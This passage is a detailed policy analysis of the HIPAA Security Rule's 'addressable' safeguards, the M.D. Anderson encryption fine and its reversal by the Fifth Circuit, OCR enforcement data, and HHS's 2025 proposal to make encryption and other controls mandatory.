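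Cost is difficult to separate from discretion, because organisations can cite it under the rule as one of their reasons for declining an addressable safeguard. Removing that reason through a mandate could matter a good deal at a hospital that can afford encryption but would rather spend the money elsewhere, though it would do less for a rural clinic that doesn't have the money. Old equipment that cannot support encryption is a similar problem, since the hospital needs a replacement or an exception whether encryption is required or addressable.

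The evidence on management is thinner. HHS relies partly on anecdotes for its view that senior managers often know little about cybersecurity, although its advisory committee also cites a 2021 survey in which only 32 per cent of acute and ambulatory care organisations had a comprehensive security programme. In the audits, one organisation had a sound risk management plan in 2013 but never updated it. A small provider's risk analysis was inadequate in 2010, much better in 2013 and detailed by 2015, although the analysis was "required" under the rule throughout.

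Inattention is the most likely explanation for the audit results, since it would lead an organisation to neglect both required and addressable safeguards. Discretion probably did additional harm in organisations that paid attention to the rule and used its flexibility to save money. The number of such organisations is unknown because they keep their written justifications in their own files.

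## What counts as implementing a safeguard: the M.D. Anderson case

Some of the organisations that OCR audited in 2016 and 2017 had planned to encrypt their data but had not done it. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, a large University of Texas hospital in Houston, did much the same on a bigger scale. OCR fined it $4,348,000 after it lost unencrypted data on about 35,000 people, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the fine in January 2021. According to JD Supra, M.D. Anderson was the first organisation covered by HIPAA to challenge a fine in a federal appeals court.

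Much of the case depended on what it means to "implement" a safeguard. A security rule can require a policy on paper, such as a manual that tells staff to encrypt laptops. It can require a deployed control, meaning someone has installed the encryption and turned it on. Or it can require a control that works, so that someone who steals the laptop cannot read the files. A deployed control may not work, as when the nurse in 2006 kept the password with an encrypted laptop.

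### The losses and the fine

The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center* (2019) describes the three losses. In April 2012 a thief took a laptop from a doctor's home. The laptop held data on 29,021 people. In July a trainee lost a USB drive with data on 2,264 people, possibly on a staff shuttle bus. Her supervisor had let her take it home, against hospital policy. In late 2013 a visiting researcher left her own USB drive, with data on 3,598 people, on her desk and later could not find it. None of the devices was encrypted, and the hospital never recovered them.

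The hospital had known about this danger for years. Administrative law judge Steven Kessel set out the history in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center, DAB CR5111* (2018). In 2005 a thief stole a laptop with data on about 4,000 patients, and the hospital's 2006 security manual told staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices. In 2008 the hospital announced a project to encrypt its computers. It suspended the work on laptops in 2009 for lack of money, before encrypting any of the several thousand it controlled, and still had not started encrypting them by August 2011.

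| Loss | Policy on paper? | Control deployed? | Did it protect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, April 2012 | Yes | No. Mass encryption of laptops began in May 2012 | No |
| Trainee's USB drive, July 2012 | Yes | No. The hospital began handing out encrypted drives in September 2012 | No |
| Researcher's USB drive, late 2013 | Yes | Mostly. Staff had encrypted drives, and the hospital had encrypted most of its computers | No |

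OCR charged the hospital with breaking two rules. For failing to encrypt, it set a penalty of $2,000 a day for 674 days, from March 2011 to January 2013, for a total of $1,348,000. For disclosing patients' information in violation of the Privacy Rule, the penalty at $1,000 per person would have been more than $31 million for 2012 and about $3.6 million for 2013, but OCR applied what it took to be the legal maximum of $1.5 million a year. The Privacy Rule penalty was therefore $3 million, more than two-thirds of the fine.

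Kessel and then the Appeals Board upheld the whole amount. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000. That matches an annual limit of $100,000 for each rule. The encryption penalty would be $100,000 for each of 2011 and 2012, plus $50,000 for the 25 days in 2013, and the disclosure penalty would be $100,000 for each of 2012 and 2013.

### Why the addressable label did not matter

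The hospital told the Appeals Board that encryption was "addressable" and therefore optional, a misreading that HHS later complained about. The Board rejected this argument. The hospital had never documented a decision that encryption was unreasonable, and its own records indicated the opposite. The university wrote in a June 2012 memo that "laptop encryption cannot be optional", and a staff presentation that September described encrypting USB drives as "reasonable and appropriate". The hospital also cited its passwords and staff training, but the Board held that these could not replace encryption without such a documented decision.

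The hospital might have had a better argument if it had used the rule's flexibility properly. When it suspended encryption in 2009, it could have recorded the cost, explained why this made encryption unreasonable for the time being, and looked for another way to protect the laptops. Kessel found no evidence that it had developed an alternative during the delay. The hospital would also have had trouble using cost as an excuse, since he described it as a multi-billion-dollar business.

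By the time the case reached the Fifth Circuit, nobody disputed that M.D. Anderson considered encryption reasonable and had tried to adopt it. In the second footnote of *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), Judge Andrew Oldham set aside the "addressable" label because the hospital's own judgment had made encryption compulsory.

HHS lost on encryption because of how it had worded the duty. If it had labelled encryption "required" in 2003 and changed nothing else, the court would still have had to interpret the instruction to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" ePHI, and would presumably have reached the same result.

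### Having a mechanism and using it

The court struck down the fine for four independent reasons. The first was that M.D. Anderson did have "a mechanism". Oldham pointed to its policy on portable devices, the encrypted USB drives it gave to staff, its training, and its encryption of e-mails and of files in its clinical software. He thought the three unencrypted devices showed only that three employees had not followed the mechanism, or that the hospital had not enforced it strictly enough.

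He imagined an organisation that spends millions of dollars on military-grade encryption for a million USB drives, but someone at the factory accidentally misses three, which a thief then steals. Under HHS's theory, he argued, the organisation would have broken the rule. But HHS had written nothing into the regulation about "how effective a mechanism must be, how universally it must be enforced". He added that the regulation did not stop an organisation from creating a mechanism by having employees sign an agreement to encrypt their devices. On that reading, a written policy would be enough, but the court did not need to go that far because M.D. Anderson had done more than collect signatures.

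The best defence of this part of the ruling is fair notice, the principle that a regulator should not fine an organisation that could not tell from the rule what it had to do. HHS did not apply one clear test. Kessel wrote that once the hospital had chosen encryption, "it was obligated to make it work", but OCR stopped the daily penalties once the hospital reported that it had encrypted 98 per cent of the computers it centrally managed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calculates in *Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement* that this left about 668 computers unencrypted. A hospital reading the rule in 2011 could not have known that 98 per cent would satisfy OCR, or whether 80 per cent would. IAPP blames this uncertainty partly on settlements, which end almost all HHS security investigations without HHS having to specify where an organisation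 fell short.

The strongest criticism, also from IAPP, is that the court concentrated on the word "mechanism" and ignored the word "implement". A hospital can have encryption software and a policy on using it without having implemented either. Oldham's careful organisation with three faulty drives has little in common with a hospital that had not begun encrypting its laptops three years after announcing that it would. He also counted the encrypted USB drives as part of the mechanism but did not mention that the hospital began handing them out only after the first two losses.

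Daniel Solove, a law professor, made a related criticism on the TeachPrivacy (2021) blog. He agreed that HHS had drafted the rule badly and that a few unencrypted devices did not prove a violation. But he thought the court should have read the rule as requiring a "reasonably effective" mechanism, because otherwise an organisation could comply by having a mechanism that did not work at all. HHS might still have lost under his reading, but the court would have had to ask whether staff knew about the encryption, how easy it was to use, and what the hospital had done to limit human error.

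Solove's reading seems better than the court's, at least for the laptops. Fair notice is a good reason not to punish a hospital for missing the last 2 per cent of its computers, but a much weaker reason to excuse one that rated portable devices a high risk in 2007 and then left its laptops unencrypted for years.

### Disclosure, equal treatment and the size of the fine

The second ground removed most of the fine. The Privacy Rule defines disclosure as the "release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging" of information outside the organisation. Kessel had reasoned that any loss of ePHI is a release, even if no one reads the data. Oldham held that the words in the definition describe acts by the organisation, so a theft from it is not a disclosure. An employee who e-mails a record to the wrong person does disclose it, even by mistake. HHS also had to prove that someone outside the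 hospital received the information, and it conceded that it could not.

Kessel had warned that under such a reading hospitals could "literally cast ePHI to the winds" without penalty, as long as OCR could not prove that anyone had received and viewed it. IAPP still thinks the court was probably right about the definition. If so, when a laptop disappears, HHS has to rely mostly on the Security Rule's duties to protect the data beforehand, which makes the court's narrow reading of the encryption duty more damaging.

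The third ground was that HHS had not treated like cases alike. M.D. Anderson cited other organisations that had lost unencrypted data and paid nothing. One was Cedars-Sinai, where a burglar stole a laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. Kessel had refused to compare penalties because the regulations did not require it, and the Board had agreed. Oldham objected that this would let an agency "give free passes to its friends and hammer its enemies" and then avoid review by pointing out that every case is different.

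Solove shared the ideal but found it unrealistic. HHS fines only a tiny fraction of the organisations that break the rules, so almost anyone it fines can find a similar case that ended without a penalty. He could not see how HHS would ever impose a fine again under the court's reasoning. That probably overstates the problem, since the court criticised HHS for failing to explain the difference between the cases. HHS could have tried to show, for example, that M.D. Anderson had known about the risk for longer or delayed more than Cedars-Sinai.

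The last ground concerned the legal limits on fines. HHS had placed the violations in the category of "reasonable cause", for an organisation that knew or should have known about a violation but was not wilfully neglectful. The statute sets the penalty for this category by referring to two other paragraphs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum:

- The minimum paragraph gives $1,000 per violation, with a limit of $100,000 a year for violations of the same requirement.
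- The maximum paragraph gives $50,000 per violation, with a limit of $1.5 million a year.

HHS had used the higher annual limit. Oldham thought the lower one obviously applied, and HHS had switched to it in April 2019, soon after the Appeals Board upheld the fine. IAPP doesn't think the answer is obvious, because the statute seems to contain two minimums and two limits, and it finds HHS's original reading reasonable. The court also faulted HHS for ignoring the lack of proven harm. HHS could not show that the losses had hurt anyone physically or financially, damaged a reputation or kept a patient from getting care.

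The lower cap on fines could matter more to a large hospital than the debate over "mechanism". If the cap limits the fine for delaying encryption to $100,000 a year, paying it may be cheaper than encrypting thousands of computers.

### How HHS would define "implement" and "deploy"

The ruling is binding only in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but HHS responded to it by proposing new wording in 2025. In the proposal, HHS disagreed that an organisation could meet the encryption duty merely by requiring employees to sign an agreement. It was also concerned that some organisations might write policies about technical safeguards and never apply them.

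The proposal would define "implement" as putting a safeguard into effect so that it is "in use, operational, and function[s] as expected throughout" the organisation. To "deploy" would mean "to configure technology for use and implement such technology", so it too would require a control that is in place and works. A policy against malicious software, for example, would count as implemented only once the organisation had put protection on all the relevant systems. Under these definitions, M.D. Anderson would clearly have been in violation when it lost the laptop.

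On a literal reading, Oldham's organisation with three faulty drives would also be in violation, because its encryption would not be working "throughout". A hospital that had encrypted 98 per cent of its computers would be in violation too, although that was enough for OCR to stop the daily penalties in 2013. HHS says, for example, that safeguards covering only "some laptops or servers" would not count. The definition would give organisations clearer notice, but many of them would be in violation at any given time, and HHS would have to explain how it chose which ones to fine. The phrase "as expected" is also vague, because it doesn't specify whose expectations count.

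A "reasonably effective" standard like Solove's would be more forgiving, but organisations and regulators would argue about what is reasonable. According to IAPP, drafters need to make clear that the law does not demand perfection, but without leaving "a hole they can drive a truck through". Legislators face a similar problem when they require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks.

HHS could adopt the new definitions and keep the addressable category. Organisations could still decline encryption for a good reason, but a hospital that had decided to encrypt would have to turn the encryption on. If HHS instead removed the category but left "implement a mechanism" undefined, every hospital would have to encrypt, but one in the Fifth Circuit could still argue that a signed agreement met the requirement.

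## How the Security Rule was enforced

M.D. Anderson challenged its fine in a federal appeals court, but few organisations investigated under the Security Rule are fined. OCR usually closes a case by giving advice or getting the organisation to fix the problem. It also tends to learn about a bad decision only after a complaint or a breach, which may come years later.

### From a complaint or breach to a penalty

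According to the *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024, anyone can complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) about a suspected violation, normally within 180 days of learning about it. OCR can also open a compliance review without a complaint, and in 2024 it did so for every reported breach that affected 500 or more people.

OCR closes many complaints immediately because they arrived too late or concern an organisation that HIPAA doesn't cover. It responds to others with *technical assistance*, which means advising the organisation on the rules instead of investigating. When OCR does investigate, it can request documents, interview staff and visit the site. If it finds a violation, it generally tries first to get the organisation to correct the problem, and most organisations cooperate.

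In more serious cases, such as those involving wilful neglect, OCR typically offers a *resolution agreement*. The organisation pays a settlement lower than the penalty OCR could seek and usually accepts a corrective action plan, which OCR monitors for a period such as one to three years. If the two sides cannot agree, OCR can propose a civil money penalty, and the organisation then has 90 days to request a hearing.

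Even a small penalty can take years to become final if the organisation contests it. In March 2022 OCR proposed to fine Gums Dental Care, a solo practice in Maryland, $70,000 for failing to give a patient her family's dental records. The practice lost before an administrative law judge and again before the Departmental Appeals Board, and the penalty became final in October 2024.

### How many cases ended in payment

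| 2024 | Complaints | Compliance reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 30,256 | 730 |
| Closed | 28,228 | 797 |
| Closed before any investigation | 26,858 | Not given |
| Organisation took corrective action | 663 | 670 |
| Ended in a settlement or penalty | 9 | 13 |
| Total paid | $1,180,781 | $8,763,831 |

OCR's report puts the number of reviews OCR opened at 730 in the text and 797 in a table. The correct figure is probably 730, because the report's breakdown of reviews by source adds up to 730, and 797 is also the number of reviews OCR closed.

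The 22 settlements and penalties came to $9,944,612. OCR closed 29,025 cases that year, and fewer than one in 1,300 ended in payment. This ratio makes OCR look more lenient than it was, since many of the complaints described nothing OCR could act on. Of the 1,370 complaints it investigated and the 797 reviews it closed, about 1 per cent combined ended in payment. For the reviews alone, nearly all of which followed a breach report, the share was 1.6 per cent.

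The median payment was about $214,000. If the payments had been split equally among all the organisations under review, each would have paid about $11,000. OCR's fines alone would give a hospital little reason to spend much on security. But OCR also got corrective action in 84 per cent of the reviews, and new safeguards can cost an organisation far more than $11,000.

Fifteen of the 22 paid cases involved the Security Rule, and OCR found an inadequate risk analysis in 14 of them. Most of the other seven concerned patients who could not get their own records. Of the 15, only the case against Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants lists violations of addressable specifications. A former contractor had got into the practice's records system three times, and OCR found that the practice lacked procedures for ending former workers' access and for setting up and changing access. OCR imposed a $1.19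 million penalty for these and two other violations. None of the 15 case descriptions includes a failure to encrypt.

### Audits, and the money for them

Until an organisation has a breach, only an audit is likely to reveal that it declined a safeguard for a poor reason. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (November 2024) reports that OCR's 2016 and 2017 audits covered 8 of the 180 requirements in its audit protocol. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and neither was a physical or technical safeguard.

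OCR had carried out no audits since 2017. In its last audits, it identified serious compliance issues at more than 70 organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, one of them about the Security Rule.

OCR's reply was mostly about funding. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, the number of complaints it received each year, including those about civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401, while its investigative staff fell from 130 to 91. OCR agreed to widen the audits if it got the funding, but refused to adopt a procedure for making sure audited organisations fixed their problems promptly. It argued that participation was voluntary and that stricter follow-up might discourage organisations from taking part.

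OCR also argued that it had no power to make an organisation fix a problem, because the organisation could choose to pay a penalty instead. It had asked Congress for authority to seek court orders. The inspector general answered that paying a penalty does not excuse an organisation from the rule. That is correct, but if an organisation pays and changes nothing, OCR still has to begin another case.

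The audits seem to have resumed, although official accounts conflict about when. HHS announced a round for 2024–2025 covering 50 organisations and the Security Rule provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR’s Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway* reports that an OCR deputy director said the audits began in December 2024, whereas OCR told Congress that a lack of money had kept it from beginning any that year. Perhaps OCR selected the organisations in December and started the audits in 2025. The new round is about a quarter the size of the last one, but it should be more informative about security.

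In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed three of its four recommendations as implemented, including the one on auditing physical and technical safeguards. It closed the fourth, on prompt correction, as unimplemented.

### Four cases about encryption

OCR has sometimes punished organisations for failing to adopt an addressable safeguard, and the clearest cases concern encryption. HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of OCR's settlements and penalties, includes four of the best-known encryption cases.

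| Organisation | What it knew | What it did | Time taken | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentra, a chain of clinics | Several of its risk analyses had identified unencrypted devices as a critical risk | Began encrypting, but incompletely and inconsistently | Over two years, from a laptop theft in 2011 to April 2014 | $1,725,220 |
| Children's Medical Center of Dallas | Consultants, and later OCR, had recommended encryption | Kept using unencrypted devices | Seven years, from the first breach report in January 2010 to January 2017 | $3,217,000 |
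| University of Rochester Medical Center | It had rated the lack of encryption a high risk, and OCR had advised it after an earlier loss | Kept allowing unencrypted devices | About six years, from a 2013 breach report to November 2019 | $3,000,000 |
| Lifespan, a Rhode Island hospital group | It had decided that encrypting laptops was reasonable and appropriate | Left laptops unencrypted | Over three years, from a laptop theft in 2017 to July 2020 | $1,040,000 |

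Children's is the only one of the four that paid a formal penalty instead of settling. According to Robinson+Cole's *Children’s Medical Center of Dallas Clobbered by OCR*, the case began with the theft of an unencrypted BlackBerry at the Dallas airport in November 2009. It held information on 3,800 patients. Children's reported a second breach in July 2013, while the first case was still open. Capehart's *Opportunity Lost, Lesson Learned* explains that OCR treated the hospital's long use of unencrypted devices, against explicit advice, as a reason for a larger penalty.

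According to The HIPAA Journal, OCR tried to settle from November 2015 to August 2016. It proposed the penalty that September, and Children's did not ask for a hearing. Greene, Williams and Baird (2017), in *To Settle or Not to Settle*, asked whether the hospital had saved money by accepting the penalty, since a settlement would have come with a corrective action plan. A large hospital might reasonably prefer to pay more and avoid years of supervision. OCR later complained to the inspector general about this choice.

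These cases show that calling a safeguard "addressable" did not stop OCR from enforcing it. But they were unusually easy to prove, because each organisation had documents, often its own, that identified the lack of encryption as a serious risk. OCR did not have to judge whether the risk of losing a BlackBerry justified the price of encryption in 2009, because the organisation had already made that judgement and then failed to act on it.

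OCR would have a harder case against a hospital that had written a plausible memo explaining why encryption was unreasonable, adopted locked cabinets instead, and then lost a laptop. OCR would have to show that the hospital's reasoning was poor at the time. None of the four cases tested a memo like that, so other hospitals can learn little from them about how good a written justification has to be.

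### Penalty tiers and credit for good practice

What an organisation knew also affects how much it can owe. The HITECH Act created four tiers of penalties. Before adjustment for inflation, they are:

| Tier | Minimum per violation | Annual limit for the same requirement, as HHS has applied it since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $100 | $25,000 |
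| Reasonable cause | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $50,000 | $1.5 million |

Before 2019, HHS applied the $1.5 million limit to every tier, including in M.D. Anderson's case. OCR can still impose high total penalties because the limits apply separately to each requirement and each year.

The lowest tier excludes organisations that should have known about a danger, which limits the incentive to stay ignorant, and failing to do a risk analysis is itself a violation. But a thorough risk analysis can later serve as evidence that the organisation knew about a danger, so a lawyer might advise a hospital to be careful about writing "critical risk" in a document unless it has the budget to address it.

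In January 2021 Congress amended the HITECH Act to reward organisations for good security. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, HHS must consider whether an organisation has shown that it had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it has, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ease the terms of a settlement. The recognised practices include guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and adopting them is voluntary.

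Like the breach notification exemption for encrypted data, this law rewards safeguards without requiring them. The exemption is probably the stronger incentive, because it helps a hospital every time an encrypted laptop goes missing, while a reduced fine helps only the few organisations that OCR fines. The 12-month period may also be too short. If HHS counts back from its own decision, an organisation under investigation for five years could adopt the practices after the breach and still earn credit.

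### The risk analysis initiative

OCR has recently concentrated on risk analysis, the duty that organisations most often neglect. *OCR enforcement and outreach emphasizes HIPAA security compliance* (Montague, 2024) describes the risk analysis initiative that OCR launched in autumn 2024. This focus is efficient for an agency with fewer than 100 investigators, because a missing risk analysis is easy to prove.

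The initiative started quickly and then slowed. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 settlements involving risk analysis between January and August 2025, followed by six months with no announcements. OCR announced the next two in February and March 2026, though the agreements were dated June 2025. The initiative had reached its 14th case by July 2026, according to *Health plan settlement marks OCR's 20th ransomware enforcement action* (Montague, 2026).

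OCR's official count for the initiative leaves out some relevant cases. In April 2026 OCR settled four ransomware investigations involving more than 427,000 people, and Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) identifies a failure of risk analysis in all four. The count rose only from 12 to 13.

The payments bear little relation to the number of people affected. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) announced in *HHS’ Office for Civil Rights Settles HIPAA Security Rule Investigation* (2026) that Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment centre in Illinois, paid $103,000 after a phishing attack exposed the data of 1,980 patients. That is about $52 per patient. Two weeks later OCR announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, a software company whose breach affected 15 million people. *Recent HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Compliance Considerations* gives its payment as $10,000, or less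 than a tenth of a cent per person. The company's finances may explain the low figure, but other organisations would struggle to predict from these two cases how much they would pay for a poor risk analysis.

The initiative does not directly address whether organisations make good decisions about addressable safeguards. An organisation could produce a thorough risk analysis and then decline encryption for a bad reason. Tech for Senior Living's *Why Is OCR Enforcing HIPAA Again in 2026?* (2026) reports that OCR's director, Paula Stannard, confirmed that the initiative would expand to cover whether organisations had reduced the risks they identified. This may bring OCR closer to reviewing decisions about addressable safeguards, because it would need to look at which safeguards an organisation chose and why.

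### Judging a decision years later

OCR can review an old decision if the organisation wrote it down. The six-year limit on keeping records does not start while a decision is still in effect, so a hospital that has declined encryption since 2010 should still be able to produce its reasons. If it can't, OCR can pursue the missing record as a violation without determining whether encryption was reasonable in 2010. The encryption cases also show that old consultants' reports and risk analyses can be damaging evidence.

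The delays are long, though. In 11 of the 15 Security Rule cases that ended in payment in 2024, more than five years had passed since OCR first received a report or opened its investigation. The median was almost six years. Newer cases are not much faster. OSF Healthcare, a hospital system based in Illinois, reported a ransomware attack in October 2021 and settled for $552,250 in July 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*).

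Long after an organisation decides whether to encrypt, an investigator has to work out what encryption cost and how likely an attack seemed at the time. Hindsight makes this harder, because a risk that looked small will look obvious once a laptop has been stolen. An organisation that decided carefully but was unlucky could get the same treatment as one that never considered the problem.

Slow enforcement also leaves patients exposed. Children's was still using unencrypted devices more than three years after it reported the stolen BlackBerry, even though OCR had told it to encrypt. OCR could not get a court order requiring encryption, and it imposed the penalty long after the second breach.

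The bigger gap is in how decisions come to OCR's attention. Breaches are a poor way to select decisions for review, since a careless hospital may go a decade without a breach and even a careful hospital can have one. More audits would help, and so would requiring organisations to submit their justifications when they make them, though OCR would need far more staff to read the submissions.

Private lawsuits can be much more expensive than OCR's settlements. In February 2023 attackers broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania, stole sensitive photographs of patients and posted some online when the network did not pay a ransom. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) compares the network's $65 million class action settlement in 2024 with the $800,000 it paid OCR in October 2026. A hospital's lawyers may therefore worry more about patients suing than about OCR, but patients, too, rarely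 have reason to sue before a breach.

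## The proposal to make every specification mandatory

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, HHS proposed to end the addressable category. It released the text on 27 December 2024 and officially published it on 6 January 2025. Organisations would have to comply with every standard and every implementation specification, apart from a few listed exceptions. The proposal would also add duties that are not in the current rule, and these account for nearly all of HHS's estimated cost.

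### New duties and exceptions

Encryption would become compulsory for all ePHI, both in storage and in transit. HHS would allow four exceptions:

- The equipment or software does not support encryption, and the organisation has a written plan to move the data to something that does.
- A patient asks for their own records in unencrypted form after hearing about the risks.
- An emergency makes encryption infeasible.
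- The equipment is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised. If the device is older or no longer supported, the organisation must also have installed the manufacturer's updates.

An organisation using an exception would have to record it at the time and adopt *compensating controls*, which are other measures that reduce the same risk. Its security official would have to approve these controls and review them at least once a year. For newer medical devices that the manufacturer still supports, following the security instructions on the label would be enough. Multi-factor authentication would also become compulsory, with the same exceptions except the one for a patient's request.

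This procedure resembles the addressable test in that the organisation still records why it departed from the specification and what it did instead. But it can depart only for a listed reason, and cost is not one of them. The imaginary hospital with 40 unencrypted laptops that control old scanners could probably keep relying on locked rooms and nightly deletion if the laptops count as part of a medical device. If they are ordinary laptops that could run encryption, the manufacturer's threat to withdraw support would not justify an exception, because it is not a listed reason.

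The first exception requires the organisation to replace the old equipment within a "reasonable and appropriate" period, but the proposal sets no maximum. A hospital with a tight budget could argue for a long period.

Organisations would also have to keep a written inventory of their equipment, software and data, and a map of how ePHI moves through their systems. They would have to divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. The current rule mostly leaves the timing of reviews and repairs to the organisation, but the proposal sets many deadlines:

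| Duty | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| End a departing worker's access | One hour after the job ends |
| Tell other organisations whose systems the worker could use | 24 hours |
| Install an available patch | 15 days for a critical risk, 30 days for a high one |
| Restore critical systems and data after a loss | 72 hours |
| Back up ePHI | Copies no more than 48 hours out of date, with a test restoration every month |
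| Scan for vulnerabilities | Every six months |
| Have an expert try to break in (penetration testing) | Every 12 months |
| Update the inventory and risk analysis, and audit compliance with the whole rule | Every 12 months |

Business associates would have to verify to their clients in writing every year that they had the technical safeguards in place. At present, a hospital can rely on a business associate's promise.

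### The flexibility that would remain

According to HHS, organisations would have to meet every duty but could still choose how. They would weigh the same four factors as now, including cost, and also how well a measure would help them keep working through an attack and recover from it. HHS would also expect them to consider whether a control had become so common that it would be unreasonable not to adopt it. A rural clinic might meet several duties by moving its records to a cloud service, or hire an outside firm instead of its own security staff.

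Some of the specifications don't set exact values. Automatic logoff must happen after a "reasonable and appropriate" period of inactivity, so a hospital could choose two minutes at a public desk and twenty in a locked office. The same wording applies to how finely an organisation divides its network and how many failed logins it allows. Disputes about what is reasonable would therefore continue, but they would concern a safeguard's settings rather than whether to have it at all.

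The loss of flexibility would be most noticeable where a safeguard has little purpose. In HHS's 2003 example, all members of a small practice had the same access to patient records. Under the proposal, that practice would have to write procedures for setting up that access, then review and test them every year.

### The advisory committee's narrower change

The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS on HIPAA, recommended a milder change in 2022, during an inquiry into health care security that ran from July 2021 to September 2023. An organisation would have to implement the specification or "adopt a documented reasonable alternative", as HHS summarises the advice, and would lose only the option of doing neither.

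| | Current rule | NCVHS's advice | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an organisation use a different safeguard? | Yes, if the specified one is not reasonable and appropriate | Yes, if the alternative is reasonable and documented | Only under a listed exception, and most specifications have none |
| Can it adopt neither? | Yes, if the alternative is also unreasonable | No | No |
| Can cost justify the departure? | Yes, as one of four factors | Probably | No |

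The committee also wanted a set of minimum requirements, including multi-factor authentication, offline backups, an end to default passwords and prompt installation of critical patches. HHS cites this part of the advice in support of its proposal, but the proposal would remove most of the choice of safeguards that the committee wanted to keep alongside the minimum.

HHS had some reason to go further. If organisations read "addressable" as "optional", they might treat "a reasonable alternative" just as casually, and OCR would still have to judge each alternative after a breach. OCR's audits also suggest that most organisations were poorly equipped to judge whether one safeguard was as good as another.

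But the committee's version would have handled unusual cases better. The hospital with the scanners could have kept its locked rooms without fitting a listed exception. HHS's approach seems preferable for encryption, because most software now includes it and the exceptions cover most of the real obstacles. The case for HHS's approach is weaker for procedures that a practice with three staff may not need.

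HHS's published list of rejected alternatives does not include the committee's version. The closest option would have let only small and rural providers use compensating controls in place of some specifications. HHS rejected it because finding suitable controls might cost a small provider as much as following the specification. That is a poor reason to refuse the choice, since a provider that found the alternative too expensive could follow the specification instead.

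### What HHS expects it to cost

HHS estimates that the proposal would cost about $9.3 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. Half of the first-year cost would fall on employers. Many employers that fund their own health plans receive ePHI about their staff, but the Security Rule does not bind them directly. The proposal would require health plans to write the rule's safeguards into their plan documents, which bind the employer. HHS counts about 742,000 such employers and expects each to spend roughly 53 hours on the work in the first year.

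The other half of the cost would fall on 1.8 million regulated entities, averaging about 21 hours and $2,550 each. HHS estimates an hour and a half for choosing and deploying multi-factor authentication, three hours for penetration testing, and four and a half hours for dividing up the network.

These are averages, and almost two-thirds of the covered establishments are the offices of doctors and other professionals. A dentist who uses a cloud-based record system might well turn on multi-factor authentication in an hour and a half. But HHS also counts 7,465 hospital sites. If each needed 400 hours to introduce it across all its staff and systems, hospitals alone would need about 3 million hours, more than HHS allows for all 1.8 million entities. HHS thinks many large organisations already have it, which would reduce the total, but the estimate allows very little time for those that don't.

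The estimate also leaves out encryption. HHS treats encryption and the equipment inventory as clarifications of existing duties, and says it cannot readily quantify the extra work. The estimate therefore includes almost no cost for ending the addressable category. That makes sense legally, since most organisations should have encrypted their data by now, but as a spending forecast it contradicts HHS's reason for the proposal, which is that organisations have not done what the rule already requires. HHS also has no estimate for compensating controls on old medical devices, because it has no reliable data on how many are in use.

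### Whether it would pay for itself

HHS calculated how many breaches the proposal would need to prevent to cover its costs, but did not predict how many it would prevent. The calculation used industry figures for the cost of a breach, about $498 for each person affected or $11.1 million for each large breach. The lower percentages below are for years with more breaches.

| Measure | Reduction needed to break even, according to HHS | Reduction needed if employers' costs are included |
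|---|---|---|
| People affected by breaches | 7–16% | 21–50% |
| Number of large breaches | 30–59% | 91% to more than 100% |

HHS's percentages cover only the regulated entities' share of the cost, about $2.25 billion a year, which leaves out two-thirds of the annual total. The last column applies the same method to the full $6.8 billion. This is a little unfair to the proposal, because it counts the employers' costs but not the benefit of better security at those employers, which HHS did not quantify.

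The two measures also give very different totals for the cost of breaches in a bad year, about $32 billion using the cost per person and about $7.5 billion using the cost per breach. The lower total is probably closer, because at $498 a person the attack on Change Healthcare alone would have cost around $96 billion. If the lower total is right, the proposal would have to prevent about a third of large breaches in a bad year just to cover the regulated entities' own costs. The hospital studies on security spending do not show whether a mandate could do that.

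The best economic argument for the proposal may be that it could prevent harm to which HHS did not assign a dollar value. A rural hospital in Illinois announced in 2023 that it would close, partly because a cyberattack had prevented it from submitting insurance claims for months. A local official expected that some residents would have to travel about 30 minutes to the nearest emergency room. A break-even calculation based on the cost of lost records does not include this kind of harm.

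HHS could also make the proposal much cheaper by leaving employers out. Nothing about ending the addressable category depends on including them.

### Small and rural providers

The proposal drew more than 4,000 public comments. Many supported stronger requirements, while others objected to the cost, the practical difficulty and the burden on small and rural providers, according to *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), the law firm Clark Hill's account of the delay.

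The objection about small providers has a legal basis, since Congress told HHS to consider their "needs and capabilities". About 90 per cent of health care providers are small by HHS's definition. A rural practice cannot spread the cost of a penetration test over thousands of patients, as a hospital can, and under the proposal it could no longer cite cost as a reason for declining the test.

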